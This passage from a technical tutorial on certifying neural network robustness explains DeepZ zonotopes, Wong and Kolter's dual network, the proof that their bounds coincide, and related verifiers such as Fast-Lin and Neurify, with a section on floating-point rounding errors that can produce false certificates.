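For a sigmoid with inputs in [-2, 2], this gives roughly y = 0.105·x + 0.5 + 0.171·e_new. The range of y is [0.119, 0.881], the same as the sigmoid's. Singh and colleagues require this match for smooth functions, and their enclosure has the smallest area of those that satisfy it. The ReLU version does not satisfy it. The smooth recipe would choose slope 0 for an unstable ReLU and return the plain interval.

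A ReLU adds a symbol only if it is unstable, but a sigmoid or tanh adds one whenever its input can vary. In a fully connected MNIST network with 3,000 hidden neurons, the affine forms can grow from 784 symbols to almost 3,800. This is the worst case for ReLUs, but with sigmoids it happens at any radius ε, and the running time hardly changes with ε.

### Why rounding matters to a proof

The formulas so far assume real numbers. If ℓ = -2 and u = 1, the slope is 1/3, which a computer cannot store exactly in binary. DeepZ instead stores the interval from the nearest representable number below 1/3 to the nearest one above. In each later calculation, it rounds lower ends down and upper ends up, so the interval always contains the true coefficient.

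A sound verifier has to account for rounding in the network as well as in its own arithmetic. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴. Subtracting first gives 1. Two machines that add the same weighted inputs in different orders can therefore get different scores. DeepZ adds a small allowance for these errors at every step, proportional to the size of the numbers involved.

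Errors this small can make a certificate false. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory. They darkened an image until MIPVerify only just certified it, found the point in its perturbation ball closest to being misclassified, and tried tiny random changes around that point. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five ways of running the network. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out.

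Loose bounds give incomplete verifiers some protection. Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, a fast bounding method, on the MNIST images. It certified 29 of the 32 originals but none of the darkened versions, so there was no false certificate to exploit. They then designed a network to defeat CROWN, and it succeeded on all five implementations.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found the same pattern with a different kind of certifier, one that bounds how fast a network's outputs can change. The certifier used exact fractions and was proved correct by a machine-checked proof. On ordinary networks, a search found no false certificate for any test image at the usual radius. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted its effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes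 almost nothing, and the network kept an accuracy of 98.33%. But with numbers that large, floating-point rounding obscured the small differences between the scores, and 24 of the 9,549 certified images had an adversarial example within the radius. After a similar change to a CIFAR-10 network, the search refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

Rounding is a minor risk for an honestly trained network but a serious one if somebody else supplies the weights. DeepZ's precautions reduce the risk without removing it. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish between bounding the ideal network and bounding the program that runs, and show that a zonotope with DeepZ's kind of allowance for rounding can miss a possible output. In double precision, adding nine ones to 2⁵³ one at a time leaves it at 2⁵³, because each addition rounds back down. If the verifier adds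 the ones together first, its lower bound comes out near 2⁵³ + 4, above the 2⁵³ that the program can produce.

They turned this into an attack by planting hidden switches in one of Wong and Kolter's robust MNIST networks. The machine's numerical precision or order of addition triggers each switch, which then makes the network misclassify nearly everything. DeepZ handled three of the five test networks correctly but falsely certified images on the other two. The switch in one of these depended on precision, and the switch in the other on an order of addition that did not occur in any of the eight environments the team tried. None of the other verifiers handled those two networks correctly either. A floating-point guarantee therefore holds only under stated assumptions about how the network will run.

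The allowances can also greatly reduce the number of images a verifier certifies. Murray measured their effect on GPUPoly, a graphics-processor version of DeepPoly, which is a later verifier from the same group. In double precision they made no difference. In single precision, even with a lenient version of the accounting, the share of CIFAR-10 images that were both correct and certified fell from 41.26% to 3.00%. Many leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN and Marabou, still assume real arithmetic throughout.

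### The DeepZ experiments

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on the first 100 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, with a limit of ten minutes per run. They first compared it with two other verifiers on a small fully connected MNIST network with 610 hidden units. AI2 was clearly slower and proved less. Fast-Lin, a bounding method for ReLU networks from the same year, proved exactly as much as DeepZ but took up to 2.5 times as long.

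The results on large convolutional networks were the more striking ones at the time:

| Dataset | Hidden units | Radius ε | Share verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

The three middle rows are for one network, ConvBig, whose running time more than triples between the smallest and the largest radius. The fall from 97% to 37% may reflect real adversarial examples in the larger ball as well as wider parallelograms. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.006 is about one and a half colour steps out of 255, compared with the 8 steps common in attack benchmarks. With 100 images, a result of 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

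These 2018 results show how well DeepZ works on networks trained to be easy to certify. Every network in the table was trained with DiffAI, a method designed for that purpose. Training against attacks alone sometimes helped too. On a fully connected MNIST network with 3,010 hidden units trained that way, DeepZ verified 95% of the properties at ε = 0.04. On the fully connected CIFAR-10 networks with ReLUs, the same kind of training made little difference to what DeepZ could prove.

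## The linear program behind the outer polytope, and its dual network

DeepZ computes a set of possible outputs and then takes the lowest margin in that set. Wong and Kolter start from the margin and ask how small it can get over the perturbation ball. A single backward pass through the network gives a guaranteed lower bound on the optimal value of their linear program for this problem.

### The adversarial polytope and the outer polytope

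The adversarial polytope is the set of all score vectors that the network produces as the input ranges over the perturbation ball B:

S = { f(x′) : x′ in B }

Despite its name, this set is usually not convex. The network is affine on inputs that share an on/off pattern, so each pattern contributes one convex piece, but their union may not be convex. For example, a network with outputs x1 and ReLU(x1), where x1 ranges over [-1, 1], can output (-1, 0) and (1, 1) but not their midpoint, (0, 0.5), because x1 = 0 gives (0, 0).

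To get a convex set, Wong and Kolter relax each unstable ReLU. Write ẑ for its pre-activation and z for its output. They replace the equation z = max(0, ẑ) with three inequalities:

z ≥ 0

z ≥ ẑ

(u − ℓ)·z ≤ u·(ẑ − ℓ)

The conditions z ≥ 0 and z ≥ ẑ keep the point on or above the ReLU's graph. The remaining condition keeps it on or below the straight line from (ℓ, 0) to (u, u). Together they describe a triangle with corners (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the graph between ℓ and u, so no convex relaxation of a single ReLU can be tighter, as Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. Stable ReLUs keep their exact equations, z = ẑ or z = 0.

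The outer polytope S′ is the set of score vectors that these conditions allow. It contains S because the true output of every ReLU satisfies the inequalities, and it is convex because all the conditions are linear. Looser bounds ℓ and u widen the triangles, which enlarges the polytope.

The three inequalities come from Ehlers's *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017). Ehlers used them in Planet, an exact verifier, to support a combinatorial search over on/off patterns. Planet takes its starting values for ℓ and u from interval arithmetic, then tightens them by solving linear programs for each neuron. Wong and Kolter kept the triangle that the inequalities define, but dropped the search and computed ℓ and u differently. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) still calls the triangle the "Planet relaxation", after Ehlers's tool.

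The same triangle also follows from the exact encoding that integer-programming verifiers use. They give each unstable ReLU a variable a, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off:

z ≥ 0,  z ≥ ẑ,  z ≤ u·a,  z ≤ ẑ − ℓ·(1 − a)

Now let a take any value between 0 and 1, so that a ReLU can be partly on. The two upper limits on z allow the largest z where they are equal, at a = (ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ). This largest value is z = u·(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), which is the top side of the triangle. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025) directly proves that this relaxation is equivalent to the triangle, a result it describes as folklore.

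### The linear program for the worst margin

Let z₁ be the perturbed input and ẑₖ the vector of scores. Let c be the vector with 1 at the true class, -1 at the rival and 0 elsewhere, so that the margin is c·ẑₖ. The smallest margin over the outer polytope is the solution of this problem:

minimise c·ẑₖ subject to

- x − ε ≤ z₁ ≤ x + ε, in every coordinate
- ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ·zᵢ + bᵢ, for each affine layer i = 1, …, k − 1
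- z = ẑ, for each ReLU that is always on
- z = 0, for each ReLU that is always off
- z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ and (u − ℓ)·z ≤ u·(ẑ − ℓ), for each unstable ReLU

The unknowns are the values z and ẑ of all the neurons. The weights, the constants, ℓ and u are known, so the objective and all the conditions are linear.

In the running example, let r1 and r2 stand for the outputs of the two relaxed ReLUs. Both pre-activations lie in [-2, 2], so the top side of each triangle is the line 0.5·p + 1. The highest output is the solution of

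maximise r1 + r2 subject to

- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- p1 = x1 + x2 and p2 = x1 − x2
- r1 ≥ 0, r1 ≥ p1 and r1 ≤ 0.5·p1 + 1
- r2 ≥ 0, r2 ≥ p2 and r2 ≤ 0.5·p2 + 1

The maximum of r1 + r2 is 3, reached for example at x1 = 1 and x2 = 0. Both pre-activations are then 1, and the triangles allow r1 = r2 = 1.5. In the real network, both ReLUs would output 1 for this input, so o would be 2. The minimum of r1 + r2 is 0, since neither can be negative.

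The linear program thus bounds o within [0, 3], which proves that o is at least -0.5 but not that it is at most 2.5. In the previous section, getting the same range required both intervals and a zonotope.

Standard solvers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, but Wong and Kolter considered this impractical here. The program has variables for every neuron, and a verifier has to solve it again for every image and every alternative class.

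### Weak duality

We can prove a bound on a linear program without solving it, by adding up its constraints. In the example, adding the two top-side inequalities gives

r1 + r2 ≤ 0.5·(p1 + p2) + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

This proves that the maximum is at most 3, using each top-side inequality once and the condition x1 ≤ 1 once.

Other combinations give other bounds. In general, we multiply each inequality by a non-negative number and each equation by any number, and add the results. The multipliers are called feasible if they make the unknowns cancel so that only a constant bounding the objective remains. The dual problem is to find the feasible multipliers that give the tightest bound. The original linear program is called the primal problem.

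Weak duality is the fact that every feasible set of multipliers gives a valid bound. Badly chosen multipliers make the bound weak but can't make it false. UC Berkeley's *Provably Robust Deep Classifiers* (2024), a course project based on Wong and Kolter's method, has students work through the consequence:

dual value ≤ minimum of the linear program ≤ true worst margin

If the number on the left is positive, so are the other two. A verifier therefore needs only one set of multipliers good enough to make the left number positive. It can find them by any method and does not need a solver.

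A linear program also has strong duality, so the best dual value equals the primal optimum. Salman and colleagues proved this for a broader family of layer-by-layer relaxations that includes the triangle relaxation. The dual bound is therefore weaker than the linear program's bound only if the multipliers are not optimal.

### The dual network

Wong and Kolter found that one backward pass through the network produces feasible multipliers. This is easiest to see by starting from the margin and substituting one layer at a time, keeping a valid lower bound at every step.

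Set νₖ = −c. The margin is then −νₖ·ẑₖ. With this sign, a positive entry belongs to a value whose increase lowers the margin.

At an affine layer, substitute ẑᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ·zᵢ + bᵢ:

−νᵢ₊₁·ẑᵢ₊₁ = −νᵢ₊₁·bᵢ − ν̂ᵢ·zᵢ, where ν̂ᵢ = Wᵢᵀ·νᵢ₊₁

Here Wᵢᵀ is the transposed weight matrix, with rows and columns exchanged. This step is exact.

The next step has to replace each ReLU output z with its pre-activation ẑ. A neuron contributes −ν̂·z to the bound. If the ReLU is always on, ν = ν̂, and if it is always off, ν = 0. For an unstable ReLU, the sign of ν̂ decides which side of the triangle to use:

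- If ν̂ is positive, a larger z lowers the margin, so the bound needs an upper limit on z. The top side of the triangle gives −ν̂·z ≥ −ν·ẑ + ℓ·ν, with ν = ν̂·u/(u − ℓ).
- If ν̂ is negative, a smaller z lowers the margin, so the bound needs a lower limit on z. The triangle has two, z ≥ 0 and z ≥ ẑ. Combining them with weights 1 − α and α gives z ≥ α·ẑ, for any α in [0, 1]. Then −ν̂·z ≥ −ν·ẑ, with ν = α·ν̂.

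A single formula covers both signs:

ν = u/(u − ℓ)·[ν̂]₊ − α·[ν̂]₋

where [ν̂]₊ = max(ν̂, 0) and [ν̂]₋ = max(−ν̂, 0). Each unstable ReLU may have its own α.

When the pass reaches the input, −ν̂₁·z₁ remains. Each coordinate of z₁ can differ from x by at most ε, so this is at least −x·ν̂₁ − ε·‖ν̂₁‖₁, where ‖ν̂₁‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Collecting everything gives the objective J:

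J = −Σᵢ νᵢ₊₁·bᵢ − x·ν̂₁ − ε·‖ν̂₁‖₁ + Σ ℓ·[ν]₊

The last sum runs over all unstable ReLUs. J is a lower bound on the margin, and each term has its own source:

| Term of J | What it accounts for |
|---|---|
| −Σᵢ νᵢ₊₁·bᵢ | the constants that the affine layers add |
| −x·ν̂₁ | the input before any perturbation |
| −ε·‖ν̂₁‖₁ | the most an attacker can gain by moving the input within the ball |
| Σ ℓ·[ν]₊ | the height of the triangles' top sides above zero at ẑ = 0 |

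The ReLU term is never positive, because ℓ is negative for every unstable ReLU. It loosens the bound, and it comes from treating an unstable ReLU as a straight line when the bound requires an upper limit on its output.

The recursion for ν is the dual network. It closely resembles backpropagation, the algorithm for computing gradients, which also multiplies by transposed weights. Backpropagation then multiplies by 1 if a ReLU is on and by 0 if it is off. The dual network does the same for stable ReLUs and uses a fraction for unstable ones. If every ReLU is stable, ν̂₁ is minus the gradient of the margin, and J is the margin at x minus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. This is the exact worst-case margin because the network is affine on the whole ball.

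Theorem 1 of Wong and Kolter states that maximising J over all the values of α is the dual of the linear program. They derive it from the multipliers of the individual constraints. At an optimum, a ReLU can't press against the top and the bottom of its triangle at the same time, except at a corner. The positive part of ν̂ therefore goes to the top side, and the negative part is divided between the two bottom sides. The share that goes to z ≥ ẑ is α. (One equation in the published proof has the multiplier for z ≥ 0 where the one for z ≥ ẑ belongs. This exchanges α and 1 − α in the derivation and leaves the theorem intact.)

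In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) rebuilt the dual network from separate modules, one for each kind of operation, so that software can assemble it automatically for a given architecture. Skip connections in the original network also appear in the dual network, but run in the opposite direction. The module for an affine layer is exact, so in a ReLU network all the looseness comes from the ReLUs.

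### The example run backwards

The running example has no constants and its ball is centred at zero, so only the input term and the ReLU term of J remain. To get an upper bound on o, we minimise −o and negate the result.

| Step | Upper bound on o | Lower bound on o |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity to minimise | −o | o |
| Start, ν₃ | 1 | -1 |
| After the output weights, ν̂₂ | (1, 1) | (-1, -1) |
| After the ReLUs, ν₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | (−α, −α) |
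| After the first-layer weights, ν̂₁ | (1, 0) | (−2α, 0) |
| Input term | -1 | −2α |
| ReLU term | -2 | 0 |
| J | -3 | −2α |
| Result | o ≤ 3 | o ≥ −2α |

The upper bound is 3 for every α, because every ν̂ at a ReLU is positive and the pass uses only the top sides. This bound is the optimum of the linear program, so no choice of multipliers can prove that o stays below 2.5.

The lower bound depends only on α. It is -2 for α = 1, -1 for α = 0.5, and 0 for α = 0, where it again equals the optimum of the linear program. If the two ReLUs have different values of α, the larger determines the bound. The claim that o is at least -0.5 has a positive guaranteed margin whenever both values are below 0.25.

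Lowering α leaves the upper bound at 3, whereas lowering the parallelograms' slope to 0 raised it to 4. The upper and lower sides of a parallelogram must have the same slope, while the triangle allows the two slopes to be chosen separately.

### A fixed choice of α

Wong and Kolter do not search for the best α. At every unstable ReLU they set

α = u/(u − ℓ)

which is the slope of the triangle's top side. In the example this is 0.5, so the bounds on o become [-1, 3]. The method then fails to prove that o is at least -0.5, although the linear program does prove it.

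In return, the backward pass becomes linear. The formula for an unstable ReLU reduces to ν = ν̂·u/(u − ℓ), whatever the sign of ν̂. Passing back through a layer of ReLUs then means multiplying by a diagonal matrix D, with 0 for each ReLU that is always off, 1 for each that is always on, and u/(u − ℓ) for each unstable one. Reversing the sign of c reverses the sign of every ν, so one pass gives both an upper and a lower bound. As UC Berkeley's project points out, each dual variable now has only one possible value, so the maximisation becomes a single evaluation.

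The appendix to Wong and Kolter's paper offers a further justification. For given values of ν̂ and ν, the amount that one unstable ReLU can take off the bound is the maximum of ν̂·z − ν·ẑ over its triangle. A linear function on a triangle is highest at a corner, so this amount is

max( 0 , −ν·ℓ , (ν̂ − ν)·u )

When ν̂ is positive, the second and third entries are equal at ν = ν̂·u/(u − ℓ), and any other ν would make one of them larger. This is why a positive ν̂ is multiplied by u/(u − ℓ).

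For negative ν̂, Wong and Kolter describe their α as the largest value that does not worsen the bound, but the corner formula gives no such limit. With ν = α·ν̂, neither of the last two entries is positive for any α in [0, 1], so the maximum is always 0. Their derivation adds a term when α exceeds u/(u − ℓ), but the same formula replaces negative totals with zero, and the total with this term is never positive. The argument therefore shows that their α is permissible, which weak duality already guarantees, but not that it is better than any other.

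The practical case for it is stronger, because a linear pass is fast and gives reasonably tight bounds on networks trained with the method. Later verifiers such as CROWN choose the lower slope separately for each neuron.

### Computing ℓ and u layer by layer

The linear program and its dual both take ℓ and u as given. If these bounds are too loose, the triangles allow the attacker combinations of neuron values that no input can produce. J can supply the bounds as well, because it bounds any linear function of a layer's pre-activations, including the value of one neuron. Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1 works forward through the network:

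1. For the first hidden layer, take the pre-activations at x, and add or subtract ε times the sum of the absolute weights into each neuron. These bounds are exact.
2. Use the bounds to sort that layer's ReLUs into always on, always off and unstable, and form the diagonal matrix D.
3. Treat each pre-activation in the next layer as if it were the network's output, and compute J for it and for its negative. This gives the next ℓ and u.
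4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the output layer.

Because the backward pass is linear, the algorithm can store its results and extend them one layer at a time, instead of starting a new pass for every neuron. It stores the linear map from the input to the current layer, the accumulated constants, and the effect of each earlier unstable ReLU on each current neuron. It updates these by multiplying them by D and the next weight matrix.

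For one neuron, let m be the value of this linear map at x, including the constants, and let w be the neuron's row of the map. Let gⱼ be the effect of the earlier unstable ReLU j, and ℓⱼ that ReLU's lower bound. The neuron's bounds are

upper bound = m + ε·‖w‖₁ − Σⱼ ℓⱼ·[gⱼ]₊

lower bound = m − ε·‖w‖₁ + Σⱼ ℓⱼ·[−gⱼ]₊

In the running example, step 1 gives [−2, 2] for both pre-activations, so both diagonal entries of D are 0.5. The map from the inputs to o is then (1, 0), and each ReLU has an effect of 0.5. With m = 0, the upper bound is 0 + 1 + 2·0.5 + 2·0.5 = 3. The lower bound is 0 − 1 = −1, since neither effect is negative.

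Interval arithmetic would give ℓ and u with much less computation, but Wong and Kolter found its bounds far too loose. They tested a network with random weights, two inputs and four hidden layers of 100 neurons each, at ε = 0.05. The true range of one output was [1.81, 1.85]. The convex outer bound was close to this range, while interval arithmetic gave [-11.68, 13.47], more than 600 times as wide.

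The extra precision takes a lot of computation. The constants need only one vector per layer, but the bounds contain absolute values and positive parts, which the algorithm can evaluate only from the individual entries. It therefore sends one vector through the network for each input coordinate, and another for each unstable ReLU, starting from that ReLU's layer. For the input alone, an MNIST image requires 784 passes, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for networks trained on the ImageNet photo collection, would require 150,528.

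In the worst case every ReLU is unstable. Doubling the number of hidden neurons then doubles the number of passes and makes each pass longer, so the total computation grows quadratically with the number of hidden neurons. Wong and colleagues describe this quadratic growth and reduce it to linear growth during training by estimating the sums with random projections. Wong and Kolter had earlier called this computation the worst-scaling part of their method, though they noted that quadratic growth is still far better than the exponential growth of a search over on/off patterns. The computation can also stay well below the worst case in practice. In the MNIST network that Wong and Kolter trained for robustness, few ReLUs in any of the three hidden layers were unstable.

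Once ℓ and u are known, checking all nine rival classes takes one batch of nine backward passes. The method is fast enough on such networks to search for the largest radius it can certify around each image. Wong and Kolter did this with Newton's method, which took five or six steps per image and recalculated the bounds at each step.

### Other shapes of ball

Only the last step of the backward pass depends on the shape of the perturbation ball. For a ball defined by another norm, the term ε·‖ν̂₁‖₁ becomes ε times the dual norm of ν̂₁, which is the largest value of ν̂₁·δ over all δ of length at most 1 in the ball's norm. If the attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to ε, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of ν̂₁. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute entry of ν̂₁. The same substitution applies to Algorithm 1, which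 also relies on J.

Suppose the inputs of the running example range over the disc of radius 1 instead of the square around it. The largest value of x1 + x2 on the disc is √2, so both pre-activations now lie in [-√2, √2]. The factors u/(u − ℓ) are still 0.5, and ν̂₁ is still (1, 0) for the upper bound, with Euclidean length 1. So J is -1 − √2, which proves that o is at most about 2.41. The method therefore proves that o stays below 2.5 on the disc, though it fails to prove this on the square. The true maximum is 2 in both cases.

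### How much the shortcut loses

The bound from Algorithm 1 can be weaker than the linear programming bound because the fixed α may not be the best one for the final margin and may also have given looser values of ℓ and u in earlier layers. Salman and colleagues measured the combined effect by solving the linear programs exactly, first for the bounds on every hidden neuron and then for the margins. Their experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and took more than 22 years of processor time.

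They tested two of their MNIST networks, each with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, at ε = 0.1. For the network trained against attacks, the dual pass gave a certified error of 71.34%, which exact linear programming reduced to 61.59%. For the network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, the certified error fell only from 18.32% to 17.24%. Wong and Kolter had seen the same pattern when they compared their bound with the exact linear program for the final margin. The two were very close on their robustly trained MNIST network, and further apart on random and normally trained ones. The dual pass is therefore nearly as tight as exact linear programming on networks trained with its bound, but it can be significantly looser on others.

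Shmuel and Katz (2026) report in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* that verifiers still typically pass such linear programs either to a solver or to a method based on duality. The paper also extends the dual network to inequalities that involve several neurons at once, and any choice of the free variables still gives a valid bound. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies the same kind of dual to differences between two networks, with α in [0, 1] as the slope of the lower line.

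Hardware is now one reason to avoid solvers. Backward passes consist of matrix multiplications, which GPUs run in parallel, while linear programming still runs mainly on CPUs. *Fit-LRP* (2026) names this as a limitation of its own verifier, which optimises the final bound exactly. Even so, that verifier outperformed leading GPU-based verifiers on some of the hardest problems in the paper's tests of physical control systems.

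## Why the zonotope and the dual network give the same bound

On the running example, DeepZ and the dual network with its fixed α both bound o within [-1, 3]. *Zonotope Domains for Lagrangian Neural Network Verification* (Jordan, Dimakis and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for every ReLU network, the smallest box around DeepZ's zonotope at any layer is given by the bounds that Wong and Kolter's method computes there. The bounds agree because, with α = u/(u − ℓ), the dual network bounds each unstable ReLU from below by a line of slope u/(u − ℓ) through the origin, which is the lower side of DeepZ's parallelogram. The upper sides coincide for any α.

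### The proof

Assume first that both methods use the same ℓ and u for every hidden neuron, and write λ = u/(u − ℓ). DeepZ's constant μ equals −½λℓ, so its formula for an unstable ReLU becomes

z = λẑ − ½λℓ·(1 + e_new)

At e_new = -1 this is the lower side of the parallelogram, λẑ, and at e_new = 1 it is the upper side, λẑ − λℓ.

Now work backwards from the output, as the dual network does. When the pass reaches this ReLU, the margin contains the term −ν̂·z. Setting ν = λν̂ and substituting for z gives

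−ν̂·z = −ν·ẑ + ½ℓν·(1 + e_new)

The first term on the right carries over to the previous layer. In the second term, ℓ is negative and 1 + e_new lies between 0 and 2, so the minimum is ℓν (at e_new = 1) if ν is positive and 0 (at e_new = -1) if ν is negative. In both cases the minimum equals ℓ·[ν]₊, which is this neuron's contribution to the ReLU term in J.

Both methods treat affine layers and stable ReLUs exactly. At the input, the remaining term −ν̂₁·z₁ is at least −x·ν̂₁ − ε·‖ν̂₁‖₁. Adding all the terms gives J with the fixed α. This value is the exact minimum over the zonotope, because every input coordinate and every unstable ReLU has its own noise symbol, and all the symbols can take their worst values at once.

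The assumption about ℓ and u follows by induction. In the first hidden layer, both methods compute the exact range of each pre-activation. If their bounds agree up to some layer, they use the same λ and ℓ for every ReLU up to that layer. The argument above then applies to each pre-activation in the next layer and to its negative, so the next ℓ and u agree too.

The proof holds for whichever linear function of the outputs we minimise. A closed convex set is determined by the minimum of every linear function over it, so the values of J for all vectors c determine the output zonotope itself as well as the box around it.

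The equality requires exact arithmetic and an ℓ∞ ball. DeepZ rounds outwards, which widens its bounds slightly. A zonotope cannot represent a disc exactly. For the disc of radius 1, the dual network proved that o is at most about 2.41, while a zonotope verifier that starts from the square around the disc gets 3. The bounds can also differ if only one method receives extra information. Jordan and colleagues give a modified ReLU step that yields a strictly smaller zonotope when separate interval bounds cut off part of the original one.

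### Generators and dual variables

The proof also tells us which numbers in the two methods correspond. If we push the zonotope through to the margin, its affine form has these parts:

| Part of the margin's affine form | Value | Where it appears in J |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | −Σᵢ νᵢ₊₁·bᵢ − x·ν̂₁ + ½Σⱼ ℓⱼνⱼ | the constants, the unperturbed input and part of the ReLU term |
| Coefficient of input symbol i | −ε·ν̂₁ᵢ | one entry of −ε·‖ν̂₁‖₁ |
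| Coefficient of the symbol from unstable ReLU j | ½ℓⱼνⱼ | the rest of the ReLU term |

To find the minimum, we subtract the absolute value of every coefficient from the centre. For ReLU j, the centre contributes ½ℓⱼνⱼ and the subtraction contributes ½ℓⱼ|νⱼ|. These add up to ℓⱼνⱼ if νⱼ is positive and cancel if it is negative.

In the running example, the affine form of −o is −1 − e1 − 0.5·e3 − 0.5·e4. The dual network has ν̂₁ = (1, 0), which gives the coefficients -1 and 0 for e1 and e2. Both ReLUs have ℓ = -2 and ν = 0.5, so each new symbol gets the coefficient ½·(-2)·0.5 = -0.5. Both methods give a minimum of -3. For the lower bound on o, the signs reverse and the ReLU terms cancel, leaving only the input term of -1.

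A second hidden layer tests the induction. Let q = ReLU(o). Both methods give o the range [-1, 3], so both use the slope 3/4 for the new ReLU. The zonotope gives

q = 1.125 + 0.75·e1 + 0.375·e3 + 0.375·e4 + 0.375·e5

with the range [-0.75, 3]. For the upper bound, the dual network has an input term of -0.75, a term of -0.75 from the new ReLU and -0.75 from each of the old ones, so J = -3. For the lower bound, only the input term survives, and J = -0.75.

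Algorithm 1 of Wong and Kolter is derived from a dual, but it runs forward through the hidden layers and stores nearly the same arrays as DeepZ. Multiplying its vectors for the input coordinates by ε and its vectors for the unstable ReLUs by −ℓ/2 gives the zonotope's generators.

### The order of the three sets

For given ℓ and u, every point of the triangle satisfies the parallelogram's inequalities. The two shapes share their upper side, and max(0, ẑ) is never below λẑ because λ lies between 0 and 1. The zonotope therefore allows every combination of neuron values that the linear program allows, and we get

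true adversarial polytope ⊆ outer polytope ⊆ zonotope

In the running example, we can draw all three sets in the plane of the two ReLU outputs:

| Set | Shape | Area | Range of o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | triangle | 2 | [0, 2] |
| Triangle relaxation | pentagon | 3.5 | [0, 3] |
| Zonotope | octagon | 7 | [-1, 3] |

The pentagon is the square [0, 2] × [0, 2] without the corner where the outputs add up to more than 3.

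The linear program can give a looser bound than the zonotope if it uses looser values of ℓ and u. For example, a further neuron, ReLU(o − 2), always has a true output of 0. Interval arithmetic puts its pre-activation in [-2, 2], and a linear program with those bounds allows an output of up to 1.5. The zonotope puts the pre-activation in [-3, 1] and bounds the output by 1. With the zonotope's ℓ and u, the linear program also gives 1. Computing good pre-activation bounds can therefore matter more than choosing the tighter relaxation.

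The "convex outer adversarial polytope" is the middle set, but the fast certificate uses the largest one. It can therefore fail to certify robust inputs that the linear program would certify, as happens with the claim that o is at least -0.5. The fast bound equals the linear program's bound when no unstable ReLU has a negative ν̂, because α then has no effect. This is why both give an upper bound of 3 on o.

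In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured the difference with Fast-Lin, their own version of the same bound. On a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, they searched for the largest radius each method could certify against a random rival class. Over 100 images, the average radius was 0.0308 for Fast-Lin and 0.0339 for linear programming, but Fast-Lin took 0.16 seconds per image and linear programming took 20.8. On a three-layer network with only 20 neurons per layer, they could also compute the exact radius, which averaged 0.0682. Fast-Lin certified an average of 0.0229 there, and their most thorough linear program certified 0.0246. In that network, relaxing the ReLUs at all caused most of the loss in precision, and using the larger set added little.

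### Fast-Lin and Neurify

Fast-Lin uses neither noise symbols nor a dual problem. Weng and colleagues bound each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines,

λẑ ≤ z ≤ λ(ẑ − ℓ)

and substitute the appropriate line according to the sign of the weight in front of it, layer by layer, until only the inputs remain. They chose parallel lines because these make the computation efficient. They noticed that their procedure for hidden bounds is the same as Algorithm 1, and described the two frameworks as arriving there "coincidentally". The searches for the largest certified radius differ, since Fast-Lin uses binary search where Wong and Kolter use Newton's method.

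Salman and colleagues confirmed that DeepZ and Fast-Lin give numerically identical bounds by translating one paper's notation into the other's. Because the bounds are identical, the two verifiers proved the same number of properties when Singh and colleagues compared them. DeepZ was up to 2.5 times as fast in that test, but its developers wrote the core routines in C, so the result is weak evidence about which direction of computation is inherently faster.

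The fourth member of the family is Neurify, introduced in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018). It combines parallel-line bounds with a search that splits unstable ReLUs into their on and off cases. Its predecessor, ReluVal, replaced the output of an unstable ReLU with a plain interval, and Wang and colleagues report that the sloped lines remove on average 59.64% more overestimation. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that Neurify's range does not always lie inside ReluVal's, because a sloped lower line can go below zero, while ReluVal's lower bound stops at zero.

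*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović et al., 2021) lists DeepZ, Wong and Kolter's method, Fast-Lin and Neurify as one relaxation. For Neurify, this is true of the simplified form that Wang and colleagues use in most of their discussion, with a single ℓ and u per neuron. Their full formula keeps separate linear functions of the inputs as lower and upper bounds, and relaxes each according to its own range. In the example with q = ReLU(o), the lower function for o is x1, which has range [-1, 1]. Its relaxation has slope 0.5, so the lower bound on q is -0.5, compared with -0.75 from DeepZ.

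### Computing forward or backward

The same bound can take very different amounts of computation depending on whether it is calculated forward or backward through the network. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) defines both modes for networks of any structure. The forward mode bounds each neuron in turn by linear functions of the network's inputs. The backward mode starts with the output and rewrites its bounds in terms of earlier and earlier layers. The accompanying software derives both automatically, much as standard libraries derive gradients.

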